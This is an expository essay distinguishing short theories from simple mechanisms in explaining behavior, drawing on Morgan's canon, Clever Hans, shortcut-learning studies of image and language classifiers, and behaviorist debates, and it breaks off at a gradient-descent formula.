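# Simple Theories and Simple Mechanisms in Explaining AI Behavior

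## Two things that "simple" can mean

Scientists who explain behavior usually prefer the simpler explanation, other things being equal. Arguments about artificial intelligence often rely on this preference, known as Ockham's razor. When a language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) gets a sum right, one observer concludes that it has learned to add. Another concludes that it has only picked up patterns from its training text, and often claims that this explanation is simpler. Psychologists had much the same argument earlier about a horse that seemed to count and chimpanzees that seemed to know what others could see. In both fields, "simple" can mean that an explanation is short to state or that the process it describes is unsophisticated, and an explanation with one of these properties often lacks the other.

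C. Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936), a British pioneer of the study of animal minds, had a dog that could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. Suppose that a passer-by sees the dog do this but never saw him learn it. One explanation is that the dog understands that the latch holds the gate shut, and lifts it because he wants to get out. This explanation fits in one sentence, and it also covers other gates, other latches and times when the dog uses a paw.

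A rival explanation is that the dog doesn't understand latches at all. He used to push his head against the gate in various places, and once, by luck, the latch went up and the gate swung open. Getting out strengthened whatever he had just done, and over many repetitions the useless pushes dropped away. This explanation requires only a very simple mechanism in the dog, but a more complicated theory. The theorist needs one rule for how similar two gates must look before the habit carries over, another to cover the paw, and a third if the dog leaves the latch alone when the road outside is empty.

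The explanation by understanding has more theory simplicity because it is shorter or more economical to state, whether one measures length, adjustable parameters or separate assumptions. The explanation by habit has more mechanism simplicity because it attributes a less sophisticated process to the dog, however long the explanation is. Morgan did not need either kind of simplicity to choose between them, because he knew the dog's history. *Morgan's Canon* (Halina, 2026) reproduces his drawing of the dog lifting the latch by accident, the "happy escape" that eventually led to the habit.

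The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* describes a related distinction in the philosophy of science between elegance, the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, and parsimony, the number of kinds of things the theory posits. A gain in one typically means a loss in the other. For example, astronomers who posited Neptune before anyone could observe it directly added a planet but could keep the laws of celestial mechanics unchanged. Theory simplicity is close to elegance, but mechanism simplicity is not quite parsimony, because a single capacity for understanding may be fewer things than a dozen habits and still be a more sophisticated process.

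People easily confuse the two senses. In a footnote to *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, Voudouris (2026) explains that "simple hypotheses" is shorthand for hypotheses that appeal to simple processes. The shorthand is harmless until people forget what it stands for and start crediting a hypothesis with being a simple theory because it proposes a simple mechanism.

### Morgan's canon and the two razors

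Morgan himself distinguished the two. His rule of 1894, which soon became known as Morgan's canon, was that nobody should attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. He then considered the objection that this rule might blind people to the simplest explanation. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* (Thomas, 1998) quotes his answer. Morgan granted that it may often seem simpler to explain animal behavior by reason than as the complex result of "mere intelligence or practical sense-experience". (Intelligence then meant only that performance improved with experience.) But he held that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He added that creation by fiat is a simpler explanation of living things than evolution, and that an earthquake is a simpler explanation of the canyon of the Colorado than a stream wearing at rock for ages.

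So Morgan conceded that his opponents' theory might be simpler, but his own explanation relied on a lower mechanism. Even Thomas, who sets out to correct misreadings of the canon, takes Morgan to have thought reasoning a simpler process than intelligence. The passage does not support that reading, because Morgan granted only that the explanation by reason might be simpler, and he placed reasoning itself higher on his scale. The conference abstract *Revisiting Morgan's Canon* may err in the other direction by claiming that the canon's purpose was to avoid simple explanations, since Morgan denied only that simplicity guarantees truth.

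The canon nevertheless quickly became a rule of parsimony. Thomas finds this reading in print by 1899 and blames much of its spread on E. G. Boring's *History of Experimental Psychology* (1929), which presented the canon as the law of parsimony applied to animals. Halina says it is still the dominant reading, citing a 2025 survey of over 200 comparative psychologists that she ran with Voudouris, Farrar and Cheke. The scientists surveyed did not seem to read the canon as a line between associative learning and cognition, although the published literature often treats it as one. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a journal article on the survey, concludes that researchers still value the canon and apply it less dogmatically than their predecessors. In an earlier survey, *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, over 70% of respondents agreed that the canon is important for interpreting experiments,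 but most of those who defended it in their own words defended an associated principle, such as parsimony.

*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* describes a widespread "simplicity programme", in which researchers treat the lower mechanism as the default and accept a higher one only after experiments have ruled out the lower one. Ockham's razor alone cannot justify this default, because the lower mechanism may require the longer theory.

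Morgan had a different justification, which philosophers have generally thought a bad one. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, disagree, though they say their main aim is to locate the argument in Morgan's thinking, not to defend it. They find two assumptions behind it: that an organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. If the lower faculty already produces all of the animal's useful behavior, a higher faculty would add no advantage, and natural selection would not have produced it. One experiment falls far short of establishing that condition. The argument also does not apply directly to a language model, because natural selection did not build the model's faculties one on top of another. An argument for a similar canon for networks would have to start from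 how training works.

In a 1903 clarification, Morgan allowed explanations by higher processes wherever there is independent evidence that the animal has those processes. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* reprints the clarification.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's razor* distinguishes two conclusions one might draw when the lower mechanism is sufficient. Suppose the dog's habit accounts for everything observed. Under the razor of silence, one asserts that he has the habit and leaves open whether he also understands latches. Under the razor of denial, one asserts that he has the habit and does not understand latches.

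Probability theory favors silence. A claim can never be less probable than the same claim with something added, so

P(A) ≥ P(A and B), and equally P(A) ≥ P(A and not-B).

Someone who claims only A takes less risk of being wrong than someone who also claims B or not-B. Not-B is an added assumption, just as B is, and "A and not-B" is no shorter than "A and B". Brevity is therefore a reason to say nothing about the dog's understanding, but not a reason to claim that he has none. That claim needs a further premise, of the kind that Morgan took from evolution.

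The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes the canon, as Morgan understood it, as a razor of denial, but his own wording is inconsistent. Thomas quotes him as "logically bound not to assume" higher faculties until someone shows good reason for them, which sounds like a razor of silence, and also as concluding that animals probably do not reason, which is a cautious denial. With AI systems, it is easy to slip in the same way from "nothing in this test requires understanding" to "the model does not understand".

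### Measuring a theory, ranking a mechanism

There are several ways to measure how simple a theory is. The oldest is to count the separate assumptions it needs to explain the behavior. This count depends on how one divides the assumptions, and it is not the same as brevity. Epstein (1984) remarks that no physicist can match the opening of Genesis for succinctness, and that we should prefer the briefer theory only when both theories account for the same facts.

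Adjustable parameters are quantities that a hypothesis leaves open and the researcher sets by fitting the data. A straight line through a scatter of points has two, its slope and its height. A curve with ten can pass exactly through any ten points with different horizontal positions, but it may miss the eleventh badly. For that reason, some statistical criteria, such as Akaike's, penalize a hypothesis for each parameter it uses.

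Description length is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis, or a hypothesis together with the data it leaves unexplained. "Write 01 five hundred times" is a short description of a thousand digits, but the results of a thousand coin tosses usually can't be described much more briefly than by listing them. The length also depends on the language used for the description.

The word "parameters" can be confusing in discussions of neural networks. Engineers use it for a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. These parameters belong to the network being studied, not to a hypothesis about it. The hypothesis that a model always repeats the last word it read has no adjustable parameters, however large the model is, while a hypothesis about a tiny network can have dozens.

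Mechanism simplicity is harder to define. Voudouris collects nine conflicting definitions of a simpler process from comparative psychology. Some researchers call a process simpler if it is common across the animal kingdom, others if it uses less energy, has fewer sub-processes, uses simpler mental representations, or needs less experience to produce the behavior. Associative learning is simple by the first definition because many species have it, but complex by the last because of the amount of experience it needs. By that last definition, some psychologists have ranked the ability to attribute mental states to others as the simpler process. Voudouris concludes that such judgments help researchers think of rival hypotheses but should play no part in choosing between them.

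Several of the nine definitions don't apply to a neural network, which has no ancestral species and no place in the animal kingdom. The more usable ones concern the number of sub-processes, the computation they require and the kind of representation they work on. So "lower" here means something like using narrower rules, fewer steps and less of a model of the situation. The ranking is rough and may not settle which of two close mechanisms is lower.

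Fit to data may do little to settle which of two explanations is correct. Voudouris describes an example from Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), who wrote two computer simulations of food-hiding in jays and other corvids. Both contain a module for hunger and a module that links each food with the place where the bird hid it. In one simulation, a third module stores memories of past retrievals and compares the present situation with them before the bird hides anything. In the other, each success or failure at a site slightly changes the bird's preference for hiding food there, and the bird recalls nothing. Although replaying memories is the higher process by most rankings, both simulations could account for the results of 28 experiments.

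### What there is to look at in a language model

A network is easier to study than a jay in one respect, because researchers can record everything that happens inside it. A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then transforms these lists through successive layers of arithmetic, which its weights determine. Finally, it produces a probability for every token that could come next.

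Training starts from weights set more or less at random. The training objective is the score that training is meant to improve, and at first it measures how accurately the model predicts the next token. The model receives a passage, and a procedure shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. These shifts add up over enormous amounts of text. Developers usually add later stages that reward helpful replies or correct solutions. None of these objectives specifies what mechanism the network should use to score well.

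After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but the internal activity, the numbers that the layers compute, changes with every input. Researchers use probes to find out what information this activity carries. For example, they might record the activity at one layer for thousands of sentences, label each sentence as past or present tense, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the recorded numbers alone. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activity contains information about tense in a form that a small classifier can extract. The network may not use that information, though. To test whether it does, researchers change the activity and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

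### Four combinations

Theory length and level of mechanism vary independently, so explanations of the dog at the gate can fall into any of four classes.

| | Low mechanism | High mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Short theory** | The dog repeats whatever movement last opened the gate. | The dog understands that the latch holds the gate shut. |
| **Long theory** | The dog has a habit, with separate rules for new gates, for the paw and for an empty road. | The dog understands latches, but gets confused when tired, distrusts new gates and feigns ignorance when watched. |

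If a short theory with a low mechanism fits all the facts, it leaves little to argue about. A theory with a high mechanism can also be long, because "it understands" can need as many qualifications as any list of habits. Most disputes are between a short theory with a high mechanism and a long theory with a low one. In those disputes, an appeal to simplicity is empty until someone says which kind they mean.

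Three questions clarify such a dispute. The first is which theory is shorter, and by what measure. The second is which mechanism is lower, and on what ranking. The third is what evidence could distinguish the explanations. This could be behavior in a new situation where their predictions differ, a record of how the system came to behave as it does, or, in a network, an experiment on the internal activity.

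## Clever Hans and classifiers that rely on one cue

Sometimes the shortest explanation also proposes the simplest mechanism, as it did for Hans, a horse in Berlin who by 1904 seemed able to read, count, do arithmetic and name musical notes. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had trained him for years. Hans gave most of his answers by tapping with his right forefoot, and many visitors left convinced that he understood the questions. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, first published in German in 1907, showed that the horse was watching his questioners.

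### Pfungst's experiments

Pfungst first compared questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers nobody present knew. In one test, the questioner showed Hans a number on a card and asked him to tap it out. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. When the card faced only the horse, he was right in 8% of 49. In another test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right. When they repeated each problem knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31.

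Next, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders. The questioner stood where the horse could hear but not see him, asked for a number, then stepped into view and asked again. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly did not. Since he wore the blinders in both conditions, discomfort could not explain the difference. Pfungst counted 11 doubtful trials separately. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, Hans had often peered around them, and von Osten had counted the doubtful trials as proof that the horse didn't need to see anyone.

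Pfungst watched von Osten closely and found that Hans was responding to the questioner's movements. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they relaxed and their heads jerked upward a little, and Hans stopped. They didn't know they were doing this. Pfungst later took the horse's part in a laboratory, tapping while other people thought of numbers, and could tell when to stop from their head movements, which were usually smaller than a millimeter.

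If these movements controlled the tapping, they should accompany every correct answer and be missing or badly timed when Hans was wrong. Questioners who held them back should get wrong answers, and anyone who made them deliberately should be able to get any answer they chose. Pfungst and his colleagues used stopwatches to check that the head moved before the horse stopped. The results were clear for two questioners but mixed for von Osten, whose movements were very hard to see. The deliberate signals gave stronger evidence. Pfungst asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind had similar results.

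Hans tapped while the questioner leaned forward and stopped when the questioner's head came up. This single rule explains both his right and wrong answers, including why he was often wrong by exactly one, since a slightly late jerk of the head allowed an extra tap. The theory that Hans could count assumed a higher mechanism, but it was also longer. It needed the added conditions that he counted only for people who knew the answer, only while he could see them, less reliably toward evening, and never from more than four and a half meters away.

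Pfungst had to find by experiment that Hans was responding to head movements, because neither Morgan's canon nor a preference for short theories favors sight over hearing or touch. A horse that stops tapping when the questioner's breathing changes needs no higher mental process than one that watches for head movements, and the theory is just as short. Pfungst ruled out breathing by holding his breath or breathing on the horse's leg, neither of which made any difference. He ruled out sound because Hans still answered correctly when the questioner stayed silent throughout.

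The rule for tapping does not cover everything Hans did. He also shook his head for "no" when the questioner's head turned slightly one way and then the other, and he fetched colored cloths by walking in the direction the questioner faced. With the cloths he also used sound, and a call such as "Wrong!" sent him on to the next one. The full theory is therefore a short list of signals. Pfungst tested the effect of calls separately by turning his back on a row of six cloths, asking for the orange one, and moving Hans three places along the row to it with three calls.

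### A classifier that looked for a source tag

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer in training or testing data but is not what the task is meant to measure. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats "Clever Hans behavior" as another name for relying on a shortcut. It describes the horse's shortcut as people's facial expressions, but Pfungst could still get correct answers with his back to Hans, because the signal to stop was a head movement.

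A classic example is an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in twenty categories. One was a deep neural network. The other used an older method called Fisher vectors, which summarizes the visual patterns in small patches of a picture and passes the summary to a simple classifier. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with scores of 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the Fisher-vector classifier. (The measure, average precision, reaches 100 when every horse picture ranks above every other picture.)

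Lapuschkin and his colleagues then made heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's output. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, a line of text naming the copyright holder. Nobody had noticed these tags when the collection became a benchmark.

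A heatmap only suggests which cue a classifier uses, so the researchers tested the cue by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network's output.

Both classifiers had passed the same test with nearly the same score. Looking for the tag is a lower mechanism than recognizing horses, so applying the canon to the scores alone would have favored the tag explanation for both classifiers, even though only one of them relied on the tag.

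### Sentences that share their words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, named the shortcuts first and then built a test that any program using them would fail. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor" but does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". A program could get the first pair right without any grammar, by answering "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, but it would get the second pair wrong.

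They had good reason to suspect this rule. MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs they used to train their models, had 2,158 examples that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it. The imbalance was even greater for two narrower rules. Under one, the answer is "yes" when the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first. Under the other, the answer is "yes" when the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first, such as a clause. The rules give the right answer for half of the 30,000 sentence pairs in the test set, called HANS, and the wrong answer for the rest.

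The best known of the four models tested was BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018. It had scored 84% on ordinary MNLI questions, and it scored between 95% and 99% on the HANS pairs where the rules work. On the pairs where the rules fail, guessing would have scored 50%, but BERT scored 16% for word overlap, 4% for unbroken stretches and 16% for grammatical units.

These scores are stronger evidence for the shortcut hypothesis than an ordinary drop in accuracy would be. The hypothesis predicted that BERT would keep predicting "yes" and so do far worse than chance on one half of the test. If the new sentences had just been harder for BERT, it should have made mistakes on both halves. People recruited online also found HANS harder than ordinary MNLI questions, but their accuracy was similar on the two halves, at 75% and 77%.

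McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models with 30,000 new pairs like those in HANS added to the training data, which made word overlap a less reliable sign of a "yes" answer. BERT now scored 100% on every part of HANS. It could probably represent the relevant grammar before the retraining, because other researchers had found that the same model did well on tests that require telling a sentence's subject from its object. But MNLI examples had rarely required it to use that information.

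Even before the retraining, the theory that BERT answers "yes" when the words overlap needed exceptions to be accurate. Among the pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, BERT scored 0% when the two sentences swapped subject and object but 39% when the first sentence joined two people with "and".

Both studies and the models in them are now old, but researchers still apply the same method to newer language models by altering the details of false-belief stories or mathematics problems.

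### A logo on every truck

Lapuschkin's classifiers came to rely on the tag because it happened to appear in pictures that people had labeled as horses. Many later systems learn from huge collections without such labels, and developers then build other programs on top of them. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found shortcuts in these systems too, including in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned by matching pictures from the internet with the text that accompanied them.

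The researchers trained a small classifier to distinguish eight kinds of truck using only CLIP's internal activity, and it reached 85.0% accuracy. Heatmaps suggested that CLIP judged two pictures of garbage trucks to be similar partly because they had the same logo in a corner. When the researchers added a logo to every picture, accuracy fell to 80.5%. They then removed the features in one of CLIP's early layers that responded most strongly to text, and accuracy on the pictures with logos returned to 85.0%. Both experiments confirmed that the classifier was using the logo as a cue.

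Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, learned from pictures without captions. Adding the logo lowered SimCLR's score by 0.3 percentage points and did not change BarlowTwins's. This fits Kauffmann and colleagues' explanation that CLIP relies on text in pictures because that text often helps match a picture with its caption.

Their medical example could matter more in practice, but it has weaker support. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images, detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% accuracy overall. But the X-rays came from two collections, and in one of them the classifier wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the X-rays from patients who did not have it. Heatmaps showed that PubMedCLIP had rated infected patients' X-rays as similar because of writing on the images. The heatmaps and the uneven errors are good evidence of a shortcut, though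 removing the writing and measuring what changes would be a more direct test.

### When removing a cue changes little

With its text features removed, CLIP scored 85.2% on the original truck pictures, about the same as before, so it did not need text to tell trucks apart. Someone who ran only this test might have concluded that CLIP ignored text, but the pasted logos could mislead it. When several cues point to the same answer, a model can use one of them and still do well without it. It is therefore safer to test a model both with the cue removed and with the cue added where it doesn't belong.

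The logo also explains only a small part of CLIP's accuracy. Even with a logo on every picture, CLIP was 80.5% accurate, while guessing among eight equally common kinds of truck would be 12.5% accurate. Someone who thinks CLIP relies entirely on shortcuts has to identify the other shortcuts it uses.

The neural network in the horse study shows how such a theory can grow. It recognized horses just as well without the source tag, so the tag was not its shortcut. Suppose a skeptic then suggests that it looks for hurdles, since many of the horse pictures come from jumping competitions, but the network still answers "horse" when researchers paint the hurdles out. The skeptic next proposes riders, and then grass when the network also recognizes horses without riders. (Only the experiment with the tag is real.) The proposed mechanism is as simple as before, because the network is still only checking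 for things that tend to appear near horses. But the theory now has four cues and needs a rule for pictures in which they disagree, while the rival theory is still just that the network responds to the shape of a horse.

A long list of cues can be true, though. The Fisher-vector classifier used several. The tag could not explain its success with the four-fifths of horse pictures that had no tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues automatically sorted its heatmaps into groups and found four strategies: relying on a horse and rider, on hurdles and similar surroundings, on the tag in upright pictures, and on the tag in wide ones. The researchers had evidence for each item on this list, whereas the imaginary skeptic added each new cue only because the previous one had failed. This is accommodation, which means fitting a hypothesis to results already known, and the skeptic has made no correct predictions.

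The short rival theory can also fail, because a network that recognizes horses by their shape can still use a shortcut for airplanes. The researchers had padded the training pictures to make them square, and the same method showed that the neural network recognized airplanes partly by the strips of plain blue sky in the padding. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers.

Many simple rules could also explain BERT's perfect score after retraining. The 30,000 added sentence pairs followed the same thirty patterns as the test, so BERT might have learned a separate rule for each pattern. To check this, McCoy and colleagues left six patterns at a time out of the added pairs and tested the retrained model on those six. In one of these experiments, BERT scored 84% on pairs whose first sentence began with a word like "probably" and 96% on pairs that began with a word like "certainly".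 It had seen neither pattern in the added pairs, so memorized rules for each pattern would not explain these scores. But in the same experiment it scored 0% on passive sentences where the right answer was "yes". The only passive pattern left in the added pairs had the answer "no". McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned to answer "no" to every passive sentence, which would mean that retraining had replaced one shortcut with another.

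## Behaviorism: simple associations and lengthening explanations

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists tried to explain all behavior roughly as Morgan had explained his dog's trick with the latch. These behaviorists held that psychology should study the observable behavior of animals and people. They proposed links between a stimulus, which acts on the senses, and a response, such as a movement or a remark. Reward, or "reinforcement", strengthens a link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hungry rat in an experimental chamber. If pressing a lever while a light is on brings food, the rat becomes more likely to press it when the light comes on again. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a favorite comparison of the time, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing lines.

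At this stage, behaviorism offered both a simple mechanism and a simple theory. The mechanism worked like a switchboard, connecting stimuli to responses, and one law about reward seemed to cover rats, pigeons and people.

### Skinner's argument against inner states

B. F. Skinner, the most influential of the later behaviorists, argued in 1953 that psychologists could leave inner states out of their explanations. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 3* reproduces his example of thirst. Knowing that an animal will drink if we make it thirsty helps only if we also know how to make it thirsty. Once we know how, for example by withholding water for a day, we can predict the drinking without mentioning thirst.

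Skinner was thinking of a causal chain. If the hours without water determine how thirsty the animal is, and its thirst determines how much it drinks, then the hours determine how much it drinks:

thirst = f(hours) and drinking = g(thirst), so drinking = g(f(hours)).

A psychologist can therefore study the relation between hours without water and drinking directly. Skinner granted that facts about the middle link might clarify this relation, but he said they "can in no way alter it". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that this is an argument for saying nothing about inner states, not for denying that they exist.

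The argument shows that some law connects hours without water to drinking, but not that the law is short or that anyone would find it without thinking about thirst. It also applies to only one causal chain. When several causes act through the same inner state, as they may in the chimpanzee experiments discussed later, positing that state can change a psychologist's predictions.

### Hempel's dilemma

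The philosopher Carl Hempel saw that the same reasoning would apply to every science. *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (Hempel, 1958) quotes Skinner and Clark Hull, a behaviorist at Yale who had asked why anyone should use several equations where one would do. Physicists write about gravitational fields and psychologists about drives, though nobody observes either directly. The purpose of such terms is to connect some observations with others. If they do, a law that connects the observations directly could replace them, and if they don't, they are unnecessary anyway. So science seems not to need them.

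Sometimes we can replace a theoretical term with observable ones without making the explanation much longer. Hempel starts with the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks. The rule mentions only observable things, but some kinds of wood sink and a hollow iron ball can float. A better rule is that a solid floats if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. Specific gravity is weight divided by volume, so anyone who wants to avoid the term can write out the division instead, which makes the rule only slightly longer.

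Many theoretical terms have no such definition. The psychologist Edward Tolman and two colleagues tried to define what it means for a rat to expect food at a certain place. Suppose the rat is hungry and has learned one path, finds that path blocked, and has several others to choose from. It expects food at the place if it will then run down the path that points straight there. Unfortunately, in standard logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so every rat that has never been in the maze would expect food there. Hempel describes a repair by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap:

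if C, then (Q if and only if E).

Here C stands for the test conditions, Q for the expectation and E for the run down the direct path. The statement doesn't specify what rats outside the test conditions expect, so researchers can connect the same expectation with other tests. But it no longer provides a phrase that could replace "expects food" everywhere.

Hempel's main reply to the dilemma is that scientists use theories for probable inferences as well as for strict deductions. Suppose that, according to a theory, white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and catches fire at about 30°C. A chemist finds a lump of something with the first three properties, concludes that it is probably white phosphorus and keeps it cool. If we delete "white phosphorus" from the theory, nothing in it connects the first three properties with the fourth, because the theory never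 included the claim that everything with those three properties catches fire at about 30°C.

A theorem by the logician William Craig shows that theoretical terms are dispensable for strict deductions. Given a suitably formalized theory, one can construct another that has the same observable consequences and no theoretical terms. Roughly, the new theory takes as its axioms all the consequences of the original that mention only observable things. There are generally infinitely many of these axioms. Behaviorists could therefore have avoided inner states and kept all the deductions, but they might have needed an endless list of axioms to do so.

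### Rats that learned without food

By then, experiments on rats had challenged the short version of the theory. In one that Hugh Blodgett reported in 1929, hungry rats ran a maze with six choice points once a day. Some found food at the end every day, and their errors fell steadily. Others found no food until the third or seventh day and hardly improved before then, but their errors dropped sharply the day after they first found it.

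Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with fourteen choice points. Some rats always found food, some never did, and some first found it on day 11. *Macmillan's Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, shows that the rats first fed on day 11 did as well on day 12 as those fed from the start, even though they had found food only once and the others had found it eleven times. If every reward strengthens the right links a little, one reward should not have had as much effect as eleven.

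Tolman proposed that the rats had learned the layout of the maze before it contained any food, and used that knowledge once they had a reason to. Ormrod (2008) describes this as the view that reward affects performance rather than learning. Tolman called learning that does not yet show in behavior "latent learning", and he later wrote that rats form a "cognitive map". A map is a higher mechanism than a set of associations, but Tolman's theory can be stated in one sentence.

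The experiments did not prove that learning can occur without reward. Even the rats that never found food made somewhat fewer errors over the days, but something other than food may have rewarded them, such as leaving the maze at the end of a run. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory textbooks, identifies the claim of unequivocal proof as one of the textbooks' persistent errors.

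Latent learning is also consistent with Skinner's argument about causal chains, because a law could directly connect the number of errors with two things we can observe, days spent in the maze and food in the goal box. But we can't learn from Skinner's argument what that law is, and the simple law that each reward adds a little strength was wrong.

### Hull's additions

Hull tried to fit such results into a stimulus-response theory. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, he wanted to calculate the exact probability of every response on every trial. He did this with intervening variables, which are inner states posited between what a system takes in and what it does. He tied each one to observable events. His 1943 book, *Principles of Behavior*, had sixteen postulates, and at its center was the equation

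E = H × D.

E is the strength of the tendency to respond. H is habit strength, which grows with rewarded practice, and D is drive, which rises with hunger. In this version, reward size affected behavior by changing how strong a habit could become. This made sudden improvement hard to explain, because the rats were no hungrier on day 12 than on day 11 and one meal could add only a little to a habit.

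By 1952 Hull had made incentive a separate factor. Leaving out some other terms, the equation became

E = H × D × K.

K depends on the size of the reward and can change quickly. Even a very small reward is now enough for habit strength to grow, so the unfed rats could have been forming habits all along because of some minor reward, such as leaving the maze. The habits had little effect until food raised K.

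Suppose, for example, that at one choice point the habit of turning the right way has strength 0.6 and the habit of turning the wrong way 0.5, with D equal to 1. The two tendencies are then 0.06 and 0.05 if K is 0.1, and 0.6 and 0.5 if K is 1. Hull also assumed that every tendency fluctuates at random from moment to moment. Fluctuations of around 0.03 would often reverse a difference of 0.01 but rarely a difference of 0.1, so errors drop as soon as K rises, even though the habits have barely changed.

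Hull still had to explain how food at the end of a maze could affect a turn near the beginning. He proposed that the rat makes slight eating movements as it runs, and that these movements produce sensations, which act as a further stimulus for the correct turn. Kenneth Spence, his best-known follower, based his account of incentive on this mechanism. Spence also added drive (D) and incentive (K) where Hull had multiplied them, and he eventually gave up the assumption that habits of this kind need reward to grow.

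None of these additions made the mechanism anything like a map. But the theory now needed unnoticed rewards, a separate incentive factor, random fluctuations and tiny eating movements that experimenters usually had not observed. Some of the additions had independent support. In 1942 Leo Crespi had found that rats quickly ran faster or slower when he changed the size of their reward, which was a reason to separate K from habit even without the problem of latent learning.

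Tolman's theory was shorter partly because it was unfinished. His rival Edwin Guthrie complained that Tolman left the rat "buried in thought", because knowing a maze does not by itself make an animal turn left. A fair comparison of length would have to count the rules a rat uses to build its map, pick a goal and convert a route into movements.

Other evidence for maps has also weakened. In 1946, Tolman and his colleagues trained 56 rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered many new paths. About a third of the rats took a path that led almost straight to where the food had been. But *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), which combines the later studies, finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for shortcutting. The original experiment also had a lamp behind the food, the only explicit cue apart from the maze. A rat could have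 chosen that path by running toward the light, which requires neither a map nor a long list of habits.

### Chomsky's review of *Verbal Behavior*

Skinner extended his approach to speech in *Verbal Behavior* (1957). Two years later the linguist Noam Chomsky published a long, hostile review of it. His main complaint was that "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have clear meanings in lever-pressing experiments but not when Skinner applies them to conversation.

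In one of Skinner's examples, a person looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner says subtle properties of the painting control this response. But the person might have said that the painting clashes with the wallpaper, hangs too low, or brings back last summer's camping trip. For every possible remark, the theorist can find a property of the painting or the situation that would have controlled it. In the laboratory, the experimenter chooses the stimulus before the rat responds, but here the theorist can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, so no remark could count against the theory.

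Chomsky made a similar objection to "reinforcement". Skinner wrote that people can reinforce themselves by talking to themselves, and that an author can be reinforced by the effect his books will have on readers he never meets. Chomsky replied that "reinforced by" had become a substitute for "wants", "likes" and "wishes for". He argued that Skinner's terms, used strictly, did not cover most of what people say, and that the experiments with rats and pigeons did not support using them loosely.

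The loose theory, that every remark is controlled by some stimulus, is very short only because it leaves out the stimuli. It doesn't predict any particular remark until someone adds what the stimulus was, and each new remark needs a new entry. With those entries included, the theory's description is no shorter than a list of what people said. Hull's theory was longer, but much of it made predictions that could fail.

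Kenneth MacCorquodale, a psychologist sympathetic to Skinner, replied in 1970 that *Verbal Behavior* offered a hypothesis for researchers to test. An experimenter could change the painting, or the person asking about it, and see which changes affected the answer. Pfungst had used much the same method to find out what controlled Clever Hans. This method answers the charge that nobody could ever identify the stimulus independently, but Skinner's book mostly interpreted examples and reported few such experiments.

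### From "just conditioning" to "just statistics"

Behaviorists claimed that apparently intelligent behavior was just conditioning. Their explanations grew longer with each awkward result, and most psychologists eventually went back to positing inner representations. Skeptics now claim that language models are just statistics, and they too add assumptions when a model does something new. So perhaps we should expect an account that posits inner representations to replace their explanation as well.

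After any success, a skeptic can suggest that the training text contained something close enough, just as Skinner could suggest some subtle property of the painting. Unless the skeptic says beforehand what would count as close enough, this is accommodation, which is also a problem for claims about today's models.

But researchers know much more about a language model than Hull knew about a rat. He had to guess from behavior how habits grow. The rule for training a network is in the computer code. In its basic form, each step changes a weight w as follows:

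new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w).

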